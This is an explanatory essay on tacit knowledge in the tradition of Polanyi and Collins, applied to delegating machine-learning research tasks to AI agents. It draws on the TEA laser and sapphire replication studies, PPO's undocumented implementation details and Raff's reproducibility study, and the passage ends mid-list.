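# Tacit Knowledge and the Delegation of Machine-Learning Research Tasks to AI Agents

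## What tacit knowledge is and what a delegated machine-learning task contains

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through contact but have not put, or cannot put, into words, diagrams or formulas. The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea, and the sociologist Harry Collins used it to explain why competent physicists could not get a copied apparatus to work from published instructions. A similar problem now arises in machine learning, where researchers delegate parts of their projects to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code and using tools over many steps. An agent starts from a task description, which here means all the written material it receives: the goal, the instructions, the files to use and the test of success. Anything the researcher knows but leaves out of the description has to reach the agent some other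 way.

### One delegated subtask

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to "find out why this 1-billion-parameter run is worse than the last one." This is a delegated subtask, a piece of a research project given to a person or system that did not plan the whole project.

The request takes some vocabulary for granted. A language model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a training run is one continuous process of fitting those numbers to data. At each step the training program takes a batch, a small sample of the text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is the loss. For text it is usually the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that in fact came next. A loss of 2.70 therefore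 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2.70}$, about 1 in 15, for the right token. In its simplest form the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss on the current batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move. The plot of loss against training steps is the loss curve. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a state of the model from which training can restart.

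Suppose the description contains the location of two folders with the code, settings and logs of both runs. It also includes the final losses (2.73 for the new run and 2.70 for the old one), permission to use eight processors for a day, and a request for a one-page explanation.

The researcher knows much more than that, and she could have typed most of it in ten minutes. Two runs with identical settings often end 0.01 apart on her system, so a gap of 0.03 is worth a day's work, while 0.01 would not have been. The new run crashed on its second night, and a colleague restarted it by hand. The old run's data included some web pages that also appeared in the test text, which may have made its result look better than it was. She has dismissed a bump in the new loss curve because she has seen dozens like it. By "worse" she means worse at programming problems, for which the loss is a stand-in. The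 team will decide next week, partly on this answer, whether to train a model ten times the size, so a confident wrong answer would do more harm than "cannot tell".

### Polanyi's sentence and Collins's five kinds

Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." He could cycle and swim, for example, without being able to say how he kept his balance or stayed afloat. His later book *The Tacit Dimension* has the better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", and gives the example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to say how. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins, points out that this sentence is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot tell at a given moment or that we never can, and that some part of what we know always stays unsaid or that all of it does.

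Collins (1974) argued in *The TEA Set* that all knowledge, however pure, has a tacit part. This would include the knowledge of people who work at keyboards, as well as physical skills such as cycling and swimming. A pupil can learn to solve equations from rules such as "change side, change sign", but also relies on knowing that *x* means the same in chalk as in ballpoint, that a capital X may mean something else, and that *x* can stand for different quantities in two equations while working the same way in both. Anyone who tries to write down all such rules ends up listing past uses of *x*, and that list does not determine how to use it next.

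The working definition of tacit knowledge comes from a later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), which defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams, descriptions or instructions. Collins listed five kinds of knowledge that a visit to a laboratory can transmit. This report adds the machine-learning examples.

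1. Concealed knowledge: the expert holds back the tricks of the trade, or the journal has no room for them. A company publishes the design of its model and keeps the recipe for its training data to itself.
2. Mismatched salience: a difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, so the expert does not realize what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. The researcher leaves out the restart by hand because everyone around her knows about it.
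3. Ostensive knowledge: pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys something that words, diagrams and photographs do not. A colleague puts a finger on the screen and says "that wobble is the kind to worry about".
4. Unrecognized knowledge: the expert does something the right way without realizing that it matters, and the visitor picks up the habit. A team shuffles its data with an old script, and nobody has noticed that the script also drops corrupted files.
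5. Uncognized knowledge: people exercise an ability, such as forming sentences in their native language, without knowing how they do it. An experienced researcher senses that an explanation of a bad run is wrong before she can find the flaw.

Collins thought concealed knowledge was philosophically dull because it comes down to secrecy or logistics, and it should cause little trouble when a researcher briefs her own agent. Mismatched salience will cause more trouble. Most of what was missing from the example falls into this category. Collins's remedy is for the two parties to watch each other work, which does not happen when an agent works overnight from a page of text.

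Some early laser builders copied a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* questions how such unrecognized knowledge can count as tacit knowledge if nobody knew it. The objection seems right about the word "knowledge", but it matters little for delegation, because the run depends on the old shuffling script whether or not anyone can be said to know this.

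### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) reclassified tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. He came to think that his earlier work had mixed up different obstacles, because they all feel the same to a learner.

| Class of 2010 | Kinds of 2001 that it takes in | What keeps it tacit | In a machine-learning team |
|---|---|---|---|
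| Relational | Concealed, mismatched salience, ostensive, unrecognized | Who deals with whom, what each assumes about the other, what anyone has noticed so far | The restart that nobody mentioned |
| Somatic | Uncognized, where the ability depends on body and brain | How human bodies and brains work | Seeing at a glance that a curve looks odd |
| Collective | Uncognized, where the ability depends on a community | People acquire it by taking part in a society | A sense of what the field accepts as an explanation |

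The relational class also includes a new type, logistically demanding knowledge. Collins's example is an old warehouseman who can walk to any part a customer describes but could not list where everything is. Numbered racks and a catalogue could replace him, but they would cost money.

Somatic knowledge matters less for machines than its fame suggests. Polanyi's rule for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into the fall along a curve whose radius $r$ is proportional to $v^2/\alpha$, where $v$ is the speed and $\alpha$ the angle of imbalance. Human reactions are too slow for a rider to use the rule, but a machine with fast feedback could. Collins adds that a person could too on a small asteroid, where everything would happen slowly enough to consult a booklet. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat grand masters largely by calculating further ahead, although the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had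 held that no computer would beat one, since nobody could write down how grand masters see the board. Likewise, an agent does not need a researcher's ability to spot an odd curve if it can compute a statistic that picks out the same curves.

Collins made a much stronger claim about collective tacit knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he held that people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". He meant that no series of small steps from present knowledge leads there, and he disclaimed any prophecy. In a reply to reviewers, he wrote that a machine can take over a great deal of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is collective knowledge. Turner (2013), in *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge*, denies that the class exists as Collins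 describes it. He argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people interact, not that something further and collective exists. If Turner is right, what would matter for an agent is how much interaction it has had or has absorbed from records, and it would not also need to belong to a society.

Collins was also writing before today's language models, which produce fluent and mostly appropriate prose although nobody wrote out the rules of usage for them. A machine may therefore be able to acquire knowledge that nobody can write down. This does not show that an agent shares a research community's standards.

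### Unwritten, too costly to write, impossible to write

In discussions of tacit knowledge, it is easy to confuse knowledge that has not been made explicit with knowledge that cannot be. Collins distinguishes eight strengths of "cannot", from logical impossibility to mere contingency, as in "I cannot tell you because I do not know what you need to know". A coarser division is enough for deciding what to delegate to an agent.

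Often the knowledge is missing only because nobody has written it down, so somebody can write it down or the agent can ask. But Collins argues that people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit but never all of it at once, because the teller would need to know everything in the learner's head and because there are always things science has not yet noticed. A longer description fills only the gaps that someone has thought of, and a first failed attempt may be the easiest way to find others.

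Sometimes writing knowledge down takes more time than it saves. If a note takes $W$ hours to write and saves $S$ hours each time someone uses it, it breaks even after $W/S$ uses. A note that takes three hours to write and saves half an hour per use breaks even after six uses. A note about a one-off diagnosis won't be used that often, but one that every agent on a project reads for a year easily will be. The warehouse owner faces the same choice. A catalogue becomes more worthwhile as the firm grows and its staff turn over, so the boundary between what is written down and what is left unwritten can move even though nobody's knowledge has changed.

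If the knowledge cannot be written down, no description will be enough. The researcher can keep that part of the work, the agent can acquire the ability by some means other than reading instructions, or a method can remove the need for the skill. Collins describes "turnkey" methods that package an experiment so that its users no longer need the know-how. Machine learning has many of these, such as software libraries with a sensible default learning rate, which most users no longer need experience to choose.

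A researcher who confuses these claims may assume that knowledge cannot be written down just because nobody has written it down, and so keep work she could have handed over after ten minutes of typing. She may also make the opposite mistake and add page after page of instructions about a judgment that instructions do not convey.

Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, recommend that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit always say for whom and when. This is useful for agents because, compared with a new doctoral student, an agent has probably seen far more of the published literature in training but far less of the particular team's work. General advice on learning rates may therefore be explicit for the agent, while knowledge of the team's most recent crash is not. Soler and Zwart also want writers to say which of Collins's four senses of "explicable"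 they mean: elaboration, transformation, mechanization or scientific explanation. Balancing on a bicycle is explicable by mechanization, since a machine can be built to do it, but elaboration, meaning fuller instructions, does not give a beginner balance. Task descriptions work by elaboration, so evidence that a machine can do a job is not evidence that a description can convey how to do it.

### An apparatus that can be copied exactly

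The physicists who tried to copy a laser or a crystal measurement had to build or obtain physical parts, and the parts varied. In machine learning, nearly all the apparatus is text and numbers. The researcher can copy the code, data, settings, logs, checkpoints and random seed exactly. The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the data. Repeating a run is slightly less exact, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time. Rounding can make $(a+b)+c$ differ from $a+(b+c)$, so two runs from the same seed can diverge unless an engineer forces a fixed order. Even so, the agent can compare two settings files line by line, restart from a checkpoint with one value changed, and read the exact documents in a given batch.

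Copying the folder solves several of Collins's problems. It transfers even unrecognized knowledge, which nobody can describe because nobody knows it is there. The old shuffling script, for example, is copied with everything else and keeps dropping corrupted files, provided the agent does not remove it. Some ostensive knowledge is transferred too. Collins accepts that an object starts to substitute for personal contact when the learner can walk around it, ask for it to be manipulated and take it apart, and an agent with the full code can do much the same. But he thinks that handling the object only makes understanding quicker, and does not give a different kind of understanding. For him, the important distinction is between learning with social contact and learning without it, and an agent with a copied folder is still learning without it.

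Among other things, the folder lacks some of the project's history. The settings file lists a learning rate of 0.0003, but it doesn't record that the team tried twice that value one week and lost four runs. Somebody then deleted the logs of those runs to save disk space.

The folder also doesn't show which of its contents matter most. If the two runs differ in forty settings, the researcher may know that thirty-eight are cosmetic. An agent without that knowledge could change the settings back one at a time, which would take forty training runs. If the fault lies in a combination of settings, there are $2^{40}$ combinations, about a trillion, and the agent has only eight processors for a day. Knowing where to look reduces the computing power needed, but that knowledge is seldom in the files. The files also don't show that "worse" meant worse at programming, or which finding would make the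 team call off next week's larger run.

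## How physicists copied a laser and a crystal measurement

Collins studied physicists who were trying to reproduce other laboratories' work. In the early 1970s, British laboratories tried to build a new Canadian laser, and in the 1990s, Western laboratories tried to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire. The physicists were competent and had published accounts to work from, but the groups Collins followed succeeded only after contact with someone who had already built the laser or made the measurement.

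### Building the TEA laser

A TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser produces a powerful infrared beam from carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s, many laboratories were raising the pressure in gas lasers to get more power. An electric current has to pass evenly through the gas to supply it with energy, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere the current tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it. Each pulse ended before an arc could form, and the short path kept the voltage manageable.

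The laser was inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had already built the simpler of its two versions could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building TEA lasers. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain. He could easily tell who had succeeded because, as he recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the beam from a working laser was strong enough to make the wall smoke.

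Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that learned to build the laser had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. In four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins traced, somebody moved for a long period. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), he added that some learners failed even after long contact with a successful builder, and that they could not tell whether they had learned enough until they tried to build the laser.

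### A long lead and a banister rail

One common failure came from using too long a wire. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor, which stores electric charge, connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was big and heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench and ran a wire up to the electrode. Collins told Physics Today that this longer wire had too much inductance for the laser to work. People who had visited a working laser had seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

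Inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. When a capacitor of capacitance $C$ discharges through an inductance $L$ with little resistance, the current takes roughly

$$t \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{LC}$$

to reach its peak. Four times the inductance doubles that time and halves the peak current. Since the laser depended on a pulse too short for an arc to form, a slow pulse defeated the design. The diagram was correct, and the thing on the bench looked like a laser. "Keep this lead short" would have fixed the problem, but the people who could have written it did not know that it mattered.

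Collins reports a similar case from Origin. One of its scientists saw that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant. The scientist said he saw this only because of his experience. Even the developers did not understand the more advanced version of the laser well, and one of them had four contradictory theories of how it worked.

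The electrodes caused the opposite problem. A source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape, known as a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. Collins estimated that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

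The equations were correct, but an equation gives a shape to any number of decimal places without giving the tolerance, which is how far the real object can depart from that shape and still work. A reader who doesn't know the tolerance may reasonably assume that precision matters. Written instructions can therefore mislead by specifying too much as well as by leaving things out. An agent could make the same mistake with a settings file by treating a learning rate as essential when someone had picked it arbitrarily at the start.

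A later journal article gave much more detail than the early ones, including scale drawings, instructions for making the machining tool, and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory decided to build a laser from it, the staff first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the staff decided to use graphite instead of aluminium and to send the machining out to a contractor. Collins published before he knew whether their laser worked.

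### Measuring the quality factor of sapphire

In the late 1990s, Collins was studying physicists who wanted to detect gravitational waves with lasers and mirrors. They needed a mirror material that would ring for a long time at a very pure tone when struck. The measure of this property is the quality factor, $Q$. If a crystal vibrates at frequency $f$, and the size of the vibration takes a time $\tau$ to fall to about 37% of its starting value, then

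$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

The small crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, a $Q$ of $5 \times 10^7$ corresponds to a decay time of under 7 minutes, and a $Q$ of $4 \times 10^8$ to about 53 minutes.

As Collins recounts, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to $4 \times 10^8$ for sapphire at room temperature for about 20 years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to repeat the result, but nobody outside Moscow measured more than about $5 \times 10^7$ until the summer of 1999. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures, while others could not rule out that the Russians had special crystals. The Russians did nothing to clear this up.

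To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks how fast the vibration dies away. Some energy always escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air. These losses add to the crystal's own:

$$\frac{1}{Q_{\text{measured}}} = \frac{1}{Q_{\text{crystal}}} + \frac{1}{Q_{\text{apparatus}}}$$

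If the crystal's true $Q$ is $4 \times 10^8$ and the experimenter measures $5 \times 10^7$, seven-eighths of the energy loss comes from the apparatus. Mistakes therefore tend to lower the reading. Collins thought this made the high Russian values more believable, because few faults could make a crystal appear to ring longer than it did.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They measured no high $Q$ on either visit. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 different suspensions over three weeks but never measured a $Q$ above about $2 \times 10^7$. When they emailed him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece. After they spent 90 hours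 in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a $Q$ of over $10^8$, the first that high in the West. They got a similar result from a crystal grown in America, and a Glasgow physicist later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

### What the Glasgow group learned

Collins matched most of the lessons from these visits to his five kinds of knowledge.

| Lesson | What changed in Glasgow | Kind of knowledge |
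|---|---|---|
| Use a rougher vacuum for trial runs | The group had pumped for about two and a half hours before each measurement; Checkhov halved this and saved the best vacuum for the final run | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
| Use a very short suspension | The group had used lengths suited to a full-size detector; a short thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
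| Take enough care over the clamp | The group saw how many tiny adjustments Checkhov was prepared to make | Ostensive |
| Choose the right thread | Fine Chinese silk replaced steel piano wire for most runs | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Apply the right amount of grease | Lard or grease from the experimenter's skin replaced a laboratory grease | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |

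Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentioned pork fat and included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread. But the book did not say that the thread was really meant to be that short, so a reader could easily assume it was drawn that way to fit the page.

Grease was the hardest part to describe. Too much made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebook. One experimenter could look at the band of grease on a crystal and judge that there was not quite enough. The group had no words for the right amount, though perhaps somebody could have weighed the grease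 or measured the width of the band.

As the table shows, Collins put several lessons under two or three kinds of knowledge, so his list is more useful as a set of reasons why something may go unsaid than as a way of sorting know-how into separate categories. He found no uncognized knowledge passing between the two groups, because both already shared what he called the "language of science". Someone who delegates research to an AI agent cannot assume that the agent shares it.

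The Glasgow leader thought the most important lesson was patience. His group used to accept a value of $Q$ once a morning's runs kept giving it. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed such a result. Collins described this patience as learning how difficult the measurement was, and that it stayed difficult after the first success. He did not put it under any of the five kinds.

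### Why they kept trying

By January 1999, nobody in the Glasgow group had seen a high $Q$ measured, even in Moscow, and the one crystal that was supposed to produce it had failed. Collins remarks that if the claim had been about a paranormal effect, people would have taken such a sequence of events almost as disproof. Yet the group's leader told Collins he had never doubted Checkhov. The leader had watched Checkhov correctly predict which adjustments would improve the reading and which would make it worse.

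That is reasonable evidence that Checkhov understood the apparatus, but weaker evidence that sapphire has a $Q$ of $4 \times 10^8$. Collins argues that people often have to trust a result before anyone can repeat it, because otherwise they give up too early. He quotes a physicist who used to build helium–neon lasers and said that nobody would believe they could work without already knowing it. But trust would also have kept the group working on a false result.

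The physicists could reasonably keep making changes until the reading rose, because most errors lowered it. This is much riskier in machine learning, where a researcher who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score may have picked a lucky run. An agent that learned only patience from Checkhov could learn to make this mistake.

### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins lists four ways in which this happens.

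1. People meet, and what was not obvious becomes obvious. This works for concealed knowledge, mismatched salience and ostensive knowledge.
2. Scientists come to understand the procedure better, so they recognize what they had been doing without noticing and can write it down.
3. Social contact spreads a skill through the community although still nobody can describe it.
4. Somebody develops a turnkey method.

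Two or three firms were already selling TEA lasers by the time Collins published in 1974. At the University of Essex, Maggs tried to combine everything known about the design by 1974 in a laser for practical use, described in *A high stability TEA CO2 laser system* (1976). The hobby site Laser Kids now gives instructions for a carbon dioxide TEA laser that uses multiple terminals to keep the inductance low, so a beginner can read about a problem that professionals once failed to solve. Hackaday's *How About a Nice Cuppa TEA Laser* (2020) calls TEA lasers "dead easy to make", although its examples use air or nitrogen and are simpler than the Canadian machine.

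Better understanding and turnkey packaging help people who never visit the original laboratory, so they should also help an agent that has only files to work from. Meetings and shared practice don't help the agent in the same way. The age of a technique therefore matters when deciding whether to delegate it. A written description with the same level of detail may be enough for a procedure people have used for ten years but useless for one a team got working last month.

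### Reporting how hard it was

Collins also proposed a small change to scientific papers. Authors would report a second-order measure of skill, meaning how hard a procedure was at first and how hard it still is. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each. New samples now take around 7 runs (roughly 1 to 13) of about 2 hours each.

Numbers like these would help a newcomer interpret failure. If we crudely treat each run as an independent trial with a 1 in 165 chance of success, 20 failures in a row will happen about 89% of the time, so they mean very little. If the chance is 1 in 7, they will happen only about 5% of the time, and something is probably wrong. People learn between runs, so the real chances change. But the Glasgow group, with its 20 suspensions and no such figures, could rely only on its trust in Checkhov when deciding whether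 to continue.

A reader can't learn how much grease to use from such a statement, but it takes only a sentence or two to write, and the author need not know which part of the procedure is difficult. It is therefore unusually easy to add to a task description, where it could stop an agent from giving up after three attempts or from using its whole budget on a method that normally works the first time. Collins thought that scientists leave it out because admitting to 165 runs would look like weakness.

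### How far the evidence goes

Both studies are small, and Collins chose the laser because it suited his argument. He says the field was probably "untypically suitable" for his thesis, since it was new and few of the scientists had picked up its know-how in their training. He also relied mostly on people's memories, although he had criticized other researchers for asking scientists where their ideas came from. The events were recent, and he could compare what people said with visible differences between their lasers, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

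Another weakness is how he found the laboratories. He asked each one to name others, and this method is likely to miss a group that worked alone from journals, which would be evidence against his claim. To look for such groups, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked research grant applications, and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire found three of the seven laboratories he already knew about, the grant applications four, and the citation search one. None of them found a new laboratory. If an isolated laboratory was as easy to find as the others, and the three checks were independent, they would all have missed it about one time in five.

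Secrecy is harder to separate from tacit knowledge. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and the British universities saw each other as competitors. Some attempts to build the laser from published articles may therefore have failed only because the authors deliberately left things out. The transformer is better evidence of tacit knowledge because people thought its inductance was unimportant, so they had no reason to hide it.

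When the Glasgow group succeeded in the sapphire study, it had a different crystal, thread and grease, and more patience, than when it failed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The result with American-grown sapphire makes it unlikely that the Russian crystals were the whole explanation. Success was also possible without personal contact. Collins mentions that an Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999 with a tungsten wire, and that an American group had apparently measured high values in glass by an entirely different method.

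He was careful about the laser too, and wrote that nobody could categorically rule out a laboratory building one from published sources. Somebody might reinvent it. A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more advanced version. The studies support the narrower claim that good scientists working from the available documents often failed at a new and poorly understood technique, and that contact with a successful practitioner often, but not always, helped.

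### Replication in psychology

More recently, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 Dutch-funded replication studies, mostly in psychology, where scientists now deliberately repeat each other's experiments. They interviewed the lead researchers and about 20 others, and observed the work in six studies.

Many of these researchers expected to follow a recipe, and one thought she would only have to transfer the tasks to a newer version of the software. They then found the instructions vague or open to several readings, and many had to ask the original authors. One researcher repeating an analysis of scanner data praised the original paper for its detail but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. This example is closer to machine learning than the laser is, because the missing knowledge was about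 analysis rather than hardware. Sharing methods openly did not remove the need to ask for help. A laboratory manager described a video call to clarify a protocol that its authors had written for other laboratories to follow.

Some of the know-how was behavioural. A research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" enough to put participants under stress, which she did by practising and copying her supervisor. The supervisor also had trainees go through the procedure as participants so they would know how it felt.

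The study also corrects Collins on some points. He had argued that scientists seldom copy an experiment closely unless they doubt the result, but several of these researchers wanted to strengthen a finding or measure it more precisely. He had also described scientists arguing about a replication after the results came in. These teams argued mostly beforehand, when they registered what would count as success, although some still disagreed afterwards about how to describe their findings.

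Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not compare teams that could consult the original authors with teams that could not, so their study cannot show how much the contact improved the results. Psychologists also have no test as clear as checking whether a laser makes a wall smoke. When a replication fails, the team may have lacked some skill, or there may have been no effect to find.

The same ambiguity affects a larger set of psychology replications, whose organizers had rated in advance how much expertise each one needed. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* reports that most replications needing moderate or high expertise found effects close to zero, with a few medium to large exceptions, even though the original effects had a similar spread to those in the easier studies. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the replicators' methods or systems differed from the originals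 in ways that mattered. Missing know-how could cause such differences, but the pattern would look much the same if the more difficult original experiments had produced more false results.

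## Details missing from machine-learning papers and task descriptions

Researchers who try to repeat a machine-learning experiment from the published paper often find, like the laser builders, that it leaves out details they need. Sometimes the author assumed that readers share a convention, such as dividing an image's brightness values by 255 before training, which Collins would call mismatched salience. Sometimes the author copied a setting from older code and never learned that it mattered, because they never tried another value. Collins would call this unrecognized knowledge.

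A task description for an agent is usually shorter than a paper and has no reviewers, so it probably leaves out more. But papers are easier to study, because anyone can compare what the authors wrote with the code they ran.

### The unwritten parts of PPO

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and reward. The model, or policy, chooses actions in a game or a simulation, and the training program makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, limits how far each update can go. Let $A$ be how much better an action turned out than expected, and let $\rho$ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

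$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\ 1-c,\ 1+c)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $c = 0.2$, a good action earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

The formula for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is short, but the code that Schulman and colleagues released with their paper did much more than implement it. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists what a programmer has to match to get the official results. Thirteen details apply to every task, and most of the rest are specific to Atari games, simulated robots or policies with memory.

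One is a small constant in Adam, the method that calculates the updates. Adam divides the running average of each parameter's gradient, $m$, by its typical size, $\sqrt{v}$:

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimizer prevents division by zero. The official PPO code sets it to $10^{-5}$, while the machine-learning library PyTorch defaults to $10^{-8}$. If a parameter's gradient is steadily about $10^{-5}$, the PPO value halves the step and the PyTorch value barely changes it. The 2017 PPO paper does not mention this constant, so someone who writes PPO in PyTorch from the paper gets a different value from the official code's without choosing it.

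The division by 255 is another of the 37 details. In informal tests for the ICLR Blog Track post, leaving it out made the first update change the policy drastically.

A third detail, the size of the initial weights in the policy's last layer, has a better-measured effect. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 policies on five simulated bodies while varying over 50 design choices. Making these weights smaller raised performance on Humanoid, the simulated human figure, by 66%. With small weights, the untrained policy behaves almost the same way whatever it observes. The size of the effect surprised the researchers because publications rarely mention how the policy is initialized.

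A method's inventors may also be wrong about which part of it works. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) examined four details that the PPO paper describes barely or not at all, training policies with every combination of them on and off, 16 in total. Three of the four were necessary for the highest rewards. Across the paper's experiments, such details affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, the older algorithm PPO was meant to improve on. Many people had credited PPO's improvement over TRPO to its clipping formula.

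A complete list of the details would not have solved the problem, because some matter much more than others. The official code also clips a second part of the training objective. The paper does not mention this clipping, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it made performance worse. Rescaling the model's reward predictions was crucial for two of the simulated bodies and harmful for a third. The policies learned little or nothing when the researchers chose all the settings at random.

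Some details survive only because people copy code. One piece of the Atari code presses the fire button at the start of games that wait for it. According to the ICLR Blog Track post, people at DeepMind and OpenAI did not know where it came from. The description "the official code" is also imprecise, because it doesn't specify a revision. On Breakout, the paper reported a score of about 275, a 2018 revision of the code scored 114, and the 2020 revision scored about 409.

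Missing details are a problem beyond PPO. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Liu and Von Werra, 2024) gives a similar list for OpenAI's 2019 work on training language models from human feedback. Both lists are public, so an agent's training data probably includes them. It cannot include the equivalent list for a method a team invented last month, and the team may not have one.

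### Raff's 255 papers

Before AI agents could attempt to implement machine-learning papers, Raff (2019) measured how often the paper alone was enough. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* reports his attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). He generally counted an attempt as a success when his own code confirmed at least three-quarters of the paper's claims.

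He also wrote to the authors of 50 papers with questions.

| What happened | Papers | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| An author replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Nobody replied | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| No contact | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The first two rows resemble Collins's laser study, in which contact with a successful builder seemed necessary, but the third row, which follows from Raff's totals, does not. Most of the papers he tackled alone contained enough detail. He probably wrote to authors mainly when he was stuck, and if so, the 4% applies to difficult papers rather than papers in general. The help also came by email, so the authors could mostly put what was missing from those 22 papers into words once somebody asked the right question.

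The replies may not be the only reason those reproductions succeeded. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, suggests that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to reply. It adds that large replication projects in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original authors. Raff thought that a reply might have made him try harder.

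Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that fully specified their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training) and 38% of those that did not specify them. He also reproduced 82% of the papers that outlined the program in almost as much detail as code and 73% of those with no outline, but only 40% of those with a terse list of steps. His explanation is that authors who gave no outline often explained the method well in another way. Many task descriptions are also short lists of steps, which can look complete while leaving most of the decisions open.

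He had access to a computer cluster and tried to reproduce ten papers that needed one, but all ten attempts failed. He suspected that authors leave out how they organized the cluster, but he could not test this. The result is a concern for anyone delegating work on large language models, because researchers train them on clusters.

All of this comes from one person, Raff, who had his own interests and gaps in knowledge. He did not record why each attempt failed, and listed the usual reasons from memory: unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the authors had not worked out, and missing settings. For some well-known algorithms, he could also consult lecture notes. The study is now mainly of historical interest. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying machine-learning results, still uses it as an illustration, but treats unreleased code and data as the more prominent obstacle.

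### Defining tacit knowledge by what recovers it

Agents now reimplement papers, as Raff did by hand. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built PaperRepro, a system that writes working code from a paper, and adapted Collins's classification to describe what the system has to find out. They treat a reimplementation as a set of decisions, $\Phi$, and ask which resources an agent needs to make each one correctly.

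- $R_0$ is the paper alone.
- $R_1$ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- $R_2$ adds execution feedback, meaning the errors, logs and scores from running an attempt.
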